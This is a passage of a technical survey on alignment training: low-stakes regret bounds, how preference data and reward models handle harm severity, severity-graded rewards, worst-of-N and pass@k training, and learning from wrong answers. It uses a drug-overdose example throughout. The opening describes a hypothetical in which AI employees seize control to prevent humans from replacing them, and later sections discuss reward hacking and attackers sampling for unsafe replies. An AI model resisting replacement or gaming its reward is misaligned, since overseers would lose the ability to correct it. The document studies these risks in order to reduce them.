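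On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how both problems could occur together. He imagined people handing most of their work to 100 billion AI employees. If that went badly, the employees might take control of the means by which people could have replaced them, which would be far worse than embezzling a little money. They could then stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

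### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 Christiano proposed dividing the alignment problem by whether a few decisions can do serious damage. In a low-stakes setting they can't, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. The model may answer a new kind of question badly for a while, but developers can collect the new cases and retrain it before the errors accumulate into serious damage.

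Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the formal version. Let ρ be the most utility that any single decision can lose, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total utility can stay within about

ρ · k · √T

of an aligned system's, up to a constant. The loss per decision is at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Christiano acknowledged that the proof covers simpler models than neural networks, though he expected something similar to hold for them.

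Suppose the constant is one, retraining takes 1,000 decisions and the system makes a billion decisions. If the worst decision does one unit of harm, the limit is about 0.03 units per decision. If the worst decision does 1,000 units of harm, the limit rises to about 32, and bringing it back to 0.03 would take a million times as many decisions. If one decision can destroy everything of value, the guarantee is useless, because there are no later decisions to bring the average back up.

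By this definition, a chatbot that occasionally recommends an overdose could be a low-stakes system. A single poisoning is terrible, but it is small compared with the total value of billions of answers, and retraining can prevent the next one. The child's family would reasonably disagree with the label. "Low stakes" describes how much harm a few errors can do relative to everything at stake, not whether those errors are acceptable. Christiano also warned that low-stakes systems could still cause a disaster through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

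Buhl and colleagues try to design a deployment that meets the definition. An AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate copy answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Training continues throughout. The safety argument allows a small fraction of bad outputs, so it also has to show that this fraction can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because a model might avoid exploring certain behaviour during training.

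Christiano had argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training data is not enough if a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage when it meets something new. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system is confused or incompetent, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal, and thought that only the malign kind might be possible to rule out. A misplaced decimal point would usually be a benign failure in this sense, so a system that met his standard could still produce the overdose.

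He suggested three approaches: searching for inputs that cause a catastrophe and training on them, proving that no such inputs exist, and inspecting the model's internal workings. Each has serious difficulties. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a search finds about 24 failures in its first year and only one more in its second. A proof needs a definition of catastrophe precise enough for a computer to check, which nobody has.

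The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now plans to treat the frequency of catastrophe as an estimation problem. Its researchers hope to build an estimator that works from a model's internal structure and holds up against adversaries, and then to train the model until the estimated frequency is acceptably low. That frequency is itself an average, in which a catastrophe counts as one and everything else as zero. The researchers hope the estimator will account for catastrophes too rare to appear in any sample.

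## Do preference data and reward models separate catastrophic from poor responses?

Scoring each harm at its true size requires scores that reflect severity, and most scores come from reward models trained on comparisons. A comparison records which of two responses a judge preferred, but not whether the other was slightly worse or could have killed someone. Several developers have added that information through graded preferences, written rules or severity labels, but few experiments have tested whether it changes how the trained model behaves.

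### What a comparison records

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses depends only on how consistently judges choose one of them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, write the relation as

e^(r(A) − r(B)) = P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)

Suppose 100 judges compare each of the following pairs.

| Better response | Worse response | Judges who choose the better one | Reward gap |
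|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | Correct dose with a spelling mistake | 95 | 2.94 |
| Useless reply | Overdose | 95 | 2.94 |
| Useless reply | Overdose with a decimal error that many judges miss | 60 | 0.41 |

The judges would call the spelling mistake trivial and the overdose a disaster, but the reward model learns the same reward gap for both. The gap is smaller in the bottom row because the danger is hard to see. So the gap reflects both how easily judges notice a difference and how much it matters to them.

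The gaps carry over into the policy. From the exact solution of the RLHF objective, Nguyen and colleagues derive that training multiplies the odds of A over B by

[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, the answer with the spelling mistake becomes 361 times rarer relative to the clean answer, but the answer with the overdose that many judges miss becomes only 2.25 times rarer relative to the useless reply.

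Consistent choices are some evidence of a strong preference, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open models, annotators agreed more often on pairs they considered clearly different. But agreement can't rise above 100%, however much worse one response is. If every judge makes the same choice, the formula puts the gap between the scores at infinity, and the gap the reward model actually learns depends on how long training runs and how strongly developers restrain the scores.

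Developers lose more information when they reduce a ranked list to one chosen and one rejected response. If they keep only the best and worst of the eight answers to the parent, the one remaining pair ranks the correct dose above the overdose. If they pair the best answer with one of the others at random, the overdose is included one time in seven. Neither method compares the overdose with the useless reply, so the reward model has to learn their order from other examples. The reduction also discards label values, which *LiPO* used to distinguish widely spread lists from closely spaced ones.

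Some developers filter preference pairs by how much the two responses' scores differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) averaged four judgements of each pair and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness reward model. Such a filter removes near ties, but an ordinary pairwise loss then treats all the remaining differences alike.

### When both responses are harmful

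A simple remedy is to label each response safe or unsafe. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model this way, using responses to 106,000 prompts. If annotators spot the decimal error, the label separates the overdose from the useless reply, but it can't separate a dose 20% too high from one ten times too high.

Nguyen and colleagues show what a binary label does to the policy. They subtract a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response, so that the reward becomes r − C · s, where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The best policy then satisfies

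π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]^(1/β) · e^(−C(s_A − s_B)/β)

If only A is unsafe, the factor on the right makes it less likely. If both responses are unsafe, that factor equals one, and raising C makes both less likely without changing the odds between them. Those odds depend on the reference policy and on which response judges found more helpful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the most helpful response to a dangerous request is often the most unsafe one, so a label like theirs could leave the more harmful of two unsafe responses as the more likely one. Replacing s with a severity score would remove this problem without otherwise changing the formula.

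Nguyen and colleagues drop every training pair in which both responses are unsafe. They reason that as the penalty C on unsafe responses grows, the best policy gives both responses almost no probability, so training on their order isn't useful. That is correct in the limit, but very large penalties made training unstable, so they used a moderate C. A real policy may still produce either response occasionally, and training on their order would then affect how much harm these failures do.

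Pairs of unsafe responses can make up a large part of a dataset. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and both were safe in 47%. In the other 18%, annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Meta excluded pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe response. Dropping the pairs with two unsafe responses would remove every comparison between a mild harm and a severe one.

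### Asking how much better

Meta also asked annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose. They could call it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered being unsure). The reward model's loss included a margin m that depended on the answer:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for pairs rated "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for successively weaker ratings. The smaller version used margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A pair with a margin of 3 must have a score gap of four points to reach the same loss as a pair with no margin and a gap of one point. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators.

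| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins helped a little where one response was most clearly better than the other. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta's researchers thought could cause problems in reinforcement learning because it can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. The researchers ran this comparison only for helpfulness, so it provides no direct evidence about harm.

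Four grades would not capture severity very well in any case. The correct dose is significantly better than both the useless reply and the overdose, so both pairs get the same margin. Strong preferences also became rarer as Llama 2 improved, because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good responses. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 and that developers usually discard preference strength.

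At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote down what makes a response good or bad instead of asking annotators for an overall judgement. They broke their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. A weighted sum of those probabilities was then added to the ordinary reward during reinforcement learning:

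total reward = reward model score + Σ weight · probability

The rules, in simplified form, classify responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable. The experiments used five classes, and in one test the researchers set the reward for each class by hand.

| Class | Reward set by hand |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 |
| Acceptable, with flaws of style | 1/3 |
| Undesired, but logical and without disallowed content | −1/3 |
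| Illogical | −1/3 |
| Contains disallowed content | −1 |

With these values, a flaw in the style of a refusal lowers the score by 2/3 of a point, the same amount as moving from an undesired but permitted reply to disallowed content. The bottom class also covers very different harms. In the example policy, an insult to Americans and a question about how to exterminate them belong to the same category.

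In the main experiments, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic responses. For a request that the model should refuse, a typical set had one ideal refusal, two bad refusals and one response with disallowed content. The goal was for every better response to score at least one point higher than every worse one, regardless of the harm involved.

On requests that called for a refusal, OpenAI's helpfulness reward model did not separate ideal refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content at all. Adding the rules, even with this coarse scale, put them in the right order. The helpfulness model's failure is direct evidence that a reward model can fail to distinguish a poor response from a harmful one, but it is unsurprising because the model's training data contained no requests for unsafe content. The error rate OpenAI used counted only comparisons with the ideal response, so it would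 not have penalized a reward model for preferring disallowed content to a bad refusal.

Human evaluators found no disallowed content in 97.3% of responses from the model trained with rules, and that model avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. The rules gave a better balance, but the evaluation counted every piece of disallowed content as one failure, however severe.

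### Labelling severity

For the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, Ji and colleagues sorted harmful question-answer pairs into three levels of severity and 19 categories, such as cybercrime and physical harm.

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
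| Severe | Harm to groups, possibly with mass casualties or lasting damage | National or international resources |

If the overdose killed the child, the harm would be rated moderate on this scale. A lawsuit against a business for using unlicensed software, one of the dataset's copyright examples, would get the same rating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a more recent scale, from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm, and puts harm to identifiable people at 3. On both scales, only large disasters get the highest level. That makes sense for a government planning its response, but a developer who wants to prevent individual deaths would need finer distinctions in the middle.

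Ji and colleagues' 28 annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before making their own decisions. Agreement ranged from 82.3% between GPT-4 and the crowd workers to 88.2% between the project managers and the researchers. These figures cover the annotation as a whole, so agreement on severity could be higher or lower. Seeing GPT-4's suggestions may also have increased people's agreement with it.

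A classifier trained on the labels identified unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy and the severity level with 85% accuracy. It assigned the correct level to 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. It may still have flagged the misclassified cases as unsafe, but a filter that used it to treat severe harm differently would have missed more than a third of the severe cases.

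The severity labels may also reflect the question more than the answer. To get a range of severities, Ji and colleagues had a language model write questions in sets of three, each more severe than the last. A reward model learns by comparing two responses to the same question, so the labels add nothing when both responses have the same level. In one of the dataset's examples, both answers explain how to hack a government database, and both are labeled severe. Annotators still had to pick the safer response when the levels matched, so the comparisons preserve some distinctions that the labels miss.

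The guidelines for judging helpfulness also told annotators to mark a pair as invalid if both answers were inaccurate, so a pair with one slightly wrong dose and one very dangerous dose might never reach training.

Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train the classifier, but not the policy. They trained their cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, on binary labels. Having annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately seemed to help. With separate judgements, the trained version of one model was more harmless than the original in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% when annotators gave a single overall preference. But Ji and colleagues did not test whether severity labels improved on binary ones.

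A graded scale does not necessarily measure severity. The training reward in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) depends on a five-point judgement of how fully a response carries out a harmful request. A response that supplies a requested slur and one that supplies working malware can both score 5. Training on such a scale can teach a model to give fewer harmful details, but not to be more careful about malware than about slurs.

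### Putting severity into the reward

For GPT-5, OpenAI made the training reward itself depend on severity. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored each response's helpfulness h and safety s between 0 and 1, and multiplied them:

reward = h · s

A response gets a safety score of 1 if it follows the policy perfectly, 0 if it severely violates the policy, and a score in between if the violation is minor or borderline. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative, so a good refusal can still earn a reward.

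This separates mild violations from severe ones, but all severe violations get a reward of zero. A safe reply with no helpfulness also gets zero. If the judge finds no helpfulness in the useless reply and recognises the overdose as a severe violation, both get zero. As with the quality labels that stopped at zero, the floor also limits how much a rare disaster can lower the average.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the remaining failures became less severe, which few other studies have done. They compared two production models, the older o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, on 620 prompts related to biological risks. A language model graded the unsafe responses based on both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. Moderate or high harm accounted for 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, including 3.7% with high harm.

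Those two models differed in many ways besides safety training, so a controlled comparison gives better evidence. The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses from the new-method model than from the refusal-trained model. They also found the new-method model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On openly malicious requests, automated grading found slightly more unsafe responses from the new-method model, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly mild.

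These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of grading severity. The new method also taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives, and it rewarded useful alternatives. Comparing this model with one trained the same way but with a binary safety score would show how much the grading contributed.

### Testing reward models on bad responses

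The usual benchmarks for reward models wouldn't reveal a problem with ranking the worst responses. RewardBench gives a reward model two responses and checks whether the better one gets the higher score. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compares losses on RewardBench's four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning) and reports that plain Bradley-Terry gave the best overall balance. But a loss that was better at separating two bad responses would have scored little higher for it on this test.

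RewardBench 2 usually gives a reward model four responses, only one of them good, and checks whether the good one scores highest. The order of the other three doesn't affect the result. On questions about drug doses, a reward model could always rank a response recommending an overdose above a useless one and still get a perfect score, as long as it ranked the response with the correct dose first.

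Meta ran a more direct test for Llama 2. The table shows how often its safety reward model agreed with annotators. Guessing would give 50%. The model in the right-hand column also learned to classify each response as safe or unsafe.

| Pair | Comparisons only | With safe/unsafe classification |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response preferred to an unsafe one | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
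| Both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |

The classification task raised the share of unsafe responses that the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%, but it barely helped the model rank them against each other. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglected differences among the worst responses, because ranking accuracy was even lower when both responses were safe, and many pairs of either kind were probably close calls. Across all the safety pairs, accuracy fell from 94.3% when annotators thought one response significantly better to 55.3% when they saw hardly any difference. Meta did not break down the results for unsafe pairs by how much the two responses differed in severity.

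So the claim that preference data and reward models handle the worst responses badly is mostly an inference. Comparisons do leave out severity, and one safety reward model from 2023 was poor at ordering unsafe responses. But these results do not show that reward models order bad responses less accurately than good ones, or that they often confuse a mild harm with a catastrophic one. A fair test would compare how accurately they order pairs of harmful responses with a large, agreed difference in severity and pairs of good responses with an equally obvious difference in quality.

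Some evidence also suggests that scores reflect severity without explicit labels. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual responses, their cost model's scores followed those grades closely on average. But averages can hide rare mistakes. A reward model that missed one misplaced decimal point in a thousand answers would still follow the grades well.

In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares pairwise preferences with direct ratings of harmlessness from −2 to +2, and concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.82 for harmlessness, but 18.0% of its ratings were −1 or lower, which shows that a model can have a reasonable average and still produce many poor results. The models did not all face the same tasks, so the ratings can't be used to rank them.

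Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model to recognise severity. The model takes a safety policy in ordinary language as input along with the conversation, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. To create training examples, the researchers had a language model list kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts under violence, and order them by severity. The language model then wrote stricter and looser guidelines, with the looser ones forbidding only the worst kinds. The researchers kept a pair only if they were 95% confident that the stricter guideline caught more than 95% of the violations that the looser one caught. The reward model learned which guideline in each pair should make a given response count as safer.

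The table shows how often each reward model chose correctly in three tests. Two of the tests use a single response with a stricter and a looser guideline. Only the Safe-RLHF test compares two responses, one of which annotators had judged safer.

| Reward model | BeaverTails guidelines | WildGuardMix guidelines | Safe-RLHF responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
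| New model without the added training data | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| New model with only the severity data added | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Full new model | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

The severity data improved the ordering by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the guideline tests used pairs built by the same procedure as the training pairs. Jiang and colleagues say they wanted to check whether the model had learned the intended order, and they make no claim about pairs built in a completely different way. Two of them inspected 100 of the guideline pairs and agreed with the intended order in 85%. The Safe-RLHF result bears more directly on whether a reward model can rank two bad responses, but it isn't broken down to show pairs in which both responses are harmful, and the training data included other examples from that dataset.

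Jiang and colleagues also used the reward model in reinforcement learning, multiplying its safety score by a helpfulness score. The resulting policies had the best combination of safety and helpfulness in all five settings, which included film production and language learning. But in every setting they were less safe than the overly cautious policies trained with an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge, so the gain came mainly from helpfulness. The average safety scores also don't show whether the remaining violations were mild or severe.

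## What changes when training targets the worst of several samples?

Grading severity changes the scores that a policy trains on, while another approach keeps the scores and changes which responses count. A developer can train a policy to make either the best or the worst of several responses to a prompt as good as possible. Balashankar and colleagues did both with one method, InfAlign, so their work comes closest to a direct comparison of the two aims.

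Training can target the best or the worst of several responses, and each aim corresponds to a way people use language models. In best-of-N sampling, a service draws N responses to a prompt and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. Worst-of-N sampling selects the lowest-scoring response instead. Balashankar and colleagues use it to model an attacker who repeats a request and keeps the least safe reply.

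### Which responses get picked

Let u be a response's rank among everything the policy might write for a prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A response is the worst of N only if the other N − 1 all rank above it, which has probability (1 − u)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the worst, so the density of outcomes at rank u is

best-of-N: N · u^(N−1)

worst-of-N: N · (1 − u)^(N−1)

When four responses are sampled from the policy, the worst of them falls in the bottom tenth of the policy's responses 34% of the time, while the best of them does so 0.01% of the time. The average score of the worst of four is a spectral risk measure, a weighted average in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones.

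Training on the worst of four samples mostly targets ordinary bad answers, because four samples rarely include a rare failure. If the policy recommends an overdose once in 10,000 answers, the worst of four will recommend one in about 1 of every 2,500 sets, and the worst of 32 in about 1 of every 313. It would take nearly 7,000 samples per set for the worst response to recommend an overdose half the time.

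### Rank, transform, train

InfAlign has three steps:

1. Draw 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, and replace each new response's reward with the share of those 100 that it beats. Ties count as half.
2. Apply a function Φ to that rank, chosen to suit best-of-N or worst-of-N.
3. Run ordinary RLHF with Φ(u) as the reward.

A response's rank is its chance of beating a random response from the reference policy, so the average rank is the ordinary win rate against that policy. Without a transform, the objective maximises this win rate minus the usual KL penalty. Moving some probability from rank 0.1 to rank 0.2 raises the win rate as much as moving the same amount from 0.8 to 0.9.

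That is no longer true when each model draws four responses and only one counts. From the formulas that Balashankar and colleagues derive, the slope of the ideal reward at rank u is

best-of-N: N · F(u)^(N−1) × N · u^(N−1)

worst-of-N: N · (1 − F(u))^(N−1) × N · (1 − u)^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's responses that rank below u. With N at 1, both slopes equal 1 everywhere, which gives back the plain rank. With N at 4, and before training has changed anything, the best-of-4 reward is about 530,000 times as steep at rank 0.9 as at rank 0.1. For worst-of-4 it is the other way round. A reward with the same slope everywhere spends effort on responses that will almost never be picked, so it is suboptimal for both.

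The ideal reward depends on F, which changes as the policy trains. Balashankar and colleagues solved for it on a toy model and found that a simple exponential did almost as well:

Φ(u) = e^(tu) for positive t, and −e^(tu) for negative t

When t is 10, a move from rank 0.9 to 1 counts about 8,100 times as much as a move from 0 to 0.1. When t is −10, the move from 0 to 0.1 counts more by the same factor.

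Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write each of the eight answers to the parent, and β is set separately for each reward so that all three trained policies have a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference policy.

| Reward | Best answer | Overdose | Best answer among four draws | Overdose among four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.5% | 12.5% | 41% | 41% |
| e^(10u), for best-of-4 | 37% | 8.2% | 84% | 29% |
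| u, for ordinary win rate | 28% | 3.6% | 73% | 14% |
| −e^(−10u), for worst-of-4 | 18% | 0.08% | 54% | 0.3% |

The best-of-4 reward barely distinguishes the useless reply from the overdose, and each ends up at 8.2%. Under the worst-of-4 reward, the useless reply is about 47 times as common as the overdose, but the parent gets the best answer half as often as under the best-of-4 reward. The reward in the middle row is not the best at either avoiding the overdose or giving the best answer.

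### What the experiments found

Balashankar and colleagues used Google's PaLM-2 S both as the policy and as the basis for the reward models. They trained for best-of-4 on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, and for worst-of-4 on the harmlessness half. They evaluated the results with a reward model based on the larger PaLM-2 M, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, close to how often human raters agree with each other on these tasks.

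Compared with the best existing method, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates were up to 5% higher for harmlessness. The best values of t were 10 and −10, as the toy model had predicted. The best-of-N gains were larger with 32 draws than with four.

Ordinary RLHF can train a model to improve either the best or the worst of several responses, and the choice makes a measurable difference, but the gains are modest. The experiments used different training data for the two aims, so they don't show how much of one must be given up to improve the other. They also didn't test whether the worst-of-4 policy had become less helpful. The harmlessness result measures how often one model's worst response beat the other's, not how harmful either was.

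The researchers kept the KL penalty on the policy itself, not on the worst of its four responses, because attackers may pick out the least safe reply but other people use the same model for ordinary work. A second limitation is that the formulas above don't cover an attacker who rewords the request each time, since the responses no longer come from a single distribution.

### A rank has no size

InfAlign's first step converts rewards to ranks, which discards how much worse one answer is than another. Balashankar and colleagues prove that rescaling the rewards leaves the ranks unchanged as long as the rewards stay in the same order. As with the labels in *LiPO*, the worst of the eight answers gets 0.0625 whether it is boring or dangerous.

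The reference sample limits how much training can penalize the worst responses. Any response worse than all 100 draws gets a rank of 0, and a response that the policy writes once in 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of appearing among those draws. With t at −10, rank 0 has a reward of −1.00 and rank 0.01 has a reward of −0.90, so training can penalize a catastrophe by at most 0.10 more than a poor answer at the first percentile.

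There are good reasons for using ranks anyway. Balashankar and colleagues found that the same reward score meant quite different things on different prompts. To test whether ranks also made a reward model harder to fool, they added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. The version that used ranks kept more of its accuracy.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that reward sizes mean much when the only evidence is pairwise comparisons. They measure a reward model's error by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. They prove that when this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. They also show that a small error does not guarantee a small loss in true reward.

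The overdose example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reward model orders every pair correctly except that it always puts the overdose first, and the policy writes the overdose once in 10,000 answers. The reward model gets only about one random pair in 5,000 wrong. But the best of 1,000 draws is an overdose 9.5% of the time, because the reward model picks an overdose whenever one appears among the draws. The win rate is still about 90%. On the scale where a useless reply scores −1 and an overdose −1,000, overdoses lower the average score by 95 points, compared with 0.1 points for a single draw.

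Sriraman and Block call this reward hacking, and they propose a version of best-of-N that penalises responses the reference policy would rarely write. It guarantees that the win rate doesn't decay as N grows, but it doesn't distinguish losses that are dull answers from losses that are answers that could cause an overdose. Annotators can label severity directly, but a method based on ranks discards those labels. If comparisons were the only possible evidence, a guarantee about wins might be the best available.

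### When one success is enough

In mathematics and programming, software can often check each attempt, and a wrong one wastes only computing time. Researchers in these fields measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The formula is the same as for at least one failure in repeated queries, but p is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In 2025 several groups began training models directly for pass@k. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the main purpose is to keep a model's answers varied so that it continues to find solutions.

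Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, illustrate the effect with a toy problem. A policy draws numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and controls only the mean. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero above 1. When the policy is scored on a single draw, the best mean puts about 8% of draws above 1. When it is scored on the best of eight draws, the best mean puts more than a third of them above 1, because only the highest reward counts. Walder and Karkhanis call such a policy more "risk tolerant".

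The same thing happened to a lesser degree on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training Gemma2-9B for the best of eight attempts instead of for one raised the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered its accuracy on a single attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) put answers into groups of k and credit every answer in a group if any one of them is right. This keeps the model from abandoning a promising approach because of a mistake at the end. On the parent's question, this rule would reward an answer that recommends an overdose if another answer in its group gave the correct dose.

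They report no loss of accuracy on single attempts, but Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found one in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. When they trained a small mathematics model for pass@8 in five runs, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 percentage points and single-attempt accuracy fell by an average of 2.40. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports substantially lower single-attempt accuracy for rival pass@k methods than for its own method.

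The conflict is odd, because on any one problem a higher p improves both measures. Barakat and colleagues trace it to the way pass@k divides effort among problems. It multiplies the training signal from each one by

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

With k at 8, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets almost five million times the weight of one that it solves 90% of the time. All the problems share the same network, so learning a hard one can make the model worse at easy ones. This happens only when the updates for hard problems conflict with those for the rest, which may be why Chen and colleagues didn't see it. The weighting also neglects problems that the model still often gets wrong. In an example from *RSPO* (2025), a model that is right half the time fails all of ten attempts less than 0.1% of the time, so pass@10 leaves it almost no room to improve.

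For the opposite goal, getting all k attempts right, the chance of success is p^k and the weight becomes k · p^(k−1). This weight is small for prompts on which a model usually fails and large for those on which it usually succeeds, but it varies little among the latter. With k at 8, a prompt that goes wrong once in 10,000 answers gets only 7% more weight than one that goes wrong once in 100. When failures are that rare, training for the worst of eight is practically the same as training for the average.

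### Learning only from wrong answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested training on only bad responses, which should go badly if attention to bad responses necessarily lowers quality. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the model learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. The table gives the share of MATH test problems solved.

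| Training | One attempt | Within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with the standard method PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model that was never rewarded for right answers came within a point of the standard method and kept all of its variety. The model that learned only from right answers repeated the solutions it had already found, and over 256 attempts it did worse than with no training.

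Zhu and colleagues explain the result token by token. Penalising a wrong answer lowers the probability of each of its tokens and redistributes that probability among the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. If those alternatives are mostly sensible, the model improves without being shown correct answers. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates stop, so training doesn't keep narrowing its answers to problems it has mastered.

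This is encouraging for people who want training to concentrate on bad responses, but mathematics is a favourable case. The untrained model got more than a third of its answers wrong, so there were plenty of mistakes to learn from. An overdose that comes up once in 10,000 answers would appear in about one in 1,250 batches of eight, so the updates would nearly stop while the model still sometimes recommended overdoses. The method also relies on the model's second choice being good, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models that already have strong knowledge of the subject. Penalising a 15 mL dose fixes the answer if the model's next most likely dose is 1.5 mL, but hardly helps the child if it is 12 mL.

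*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors. A response that recommends an overdose because of a misplaced decimal point is worded almost the same as a correct one, so such responses could be unusually instructive examples if developers can find enough of them.

### Who chooses the sample

Whether to train for the best or the worst sample depends mostly on who or what picks from the samples, and on what happens to the rest. A proof checker rejects every failed proof before anyone relies on it, so the failures do a mathematician no harm even if the model fails nine times out of ten. An attacker ignores the safe replies and uses the harmful one. When millions of people each get a single answer, all the answers are used, including the bad ones.

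Many uses fall in between. Barakat and colleagues point out that developers often can't run several attempts, or have no reliable checker for some prompts, and then need the first answer to be right. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) calls single-attempt accuracy "the deployment metric". A reward model is a kind of checker, but it can select the failure it was supposed to catch, as the best-of-1,000 example shows.

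The difference is clearest with AI agents, because a failed attempt may already have changed something. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave current models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks with 20 successes, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts but second on this measure, with 46.89%. A company that keeps the best of 20 drafts should therefore choose a different model from one that lets an agent edit its accounts 20 times a day. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap for coding agents, whose scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to pass rather than at least one.

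These tests still reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) explicitly takes the lowest of k scores and checks whether it clears a threshold. An agent that leaves a form half finished and one that pays the wrong supplier can both get the same failing result.

Best-of-N training would make sense for the parent's question if a program checked every dose against the child's weight before anyone saw it. Without such a check, families see the worst responses as often as the model produces them. The same model may also write code for people who have a checker. Developers could use a positive t for programming prompts and a negative one for medical prompts, much as Balashankar and colleagues matched t to their datasets. But the prompts would share one network, and the results of Barakat and colleagues suggest that encouraging risk-taking on hard programming problems might also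 affect responses to other prompts.

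## Does training on the worst fraction of responses work?

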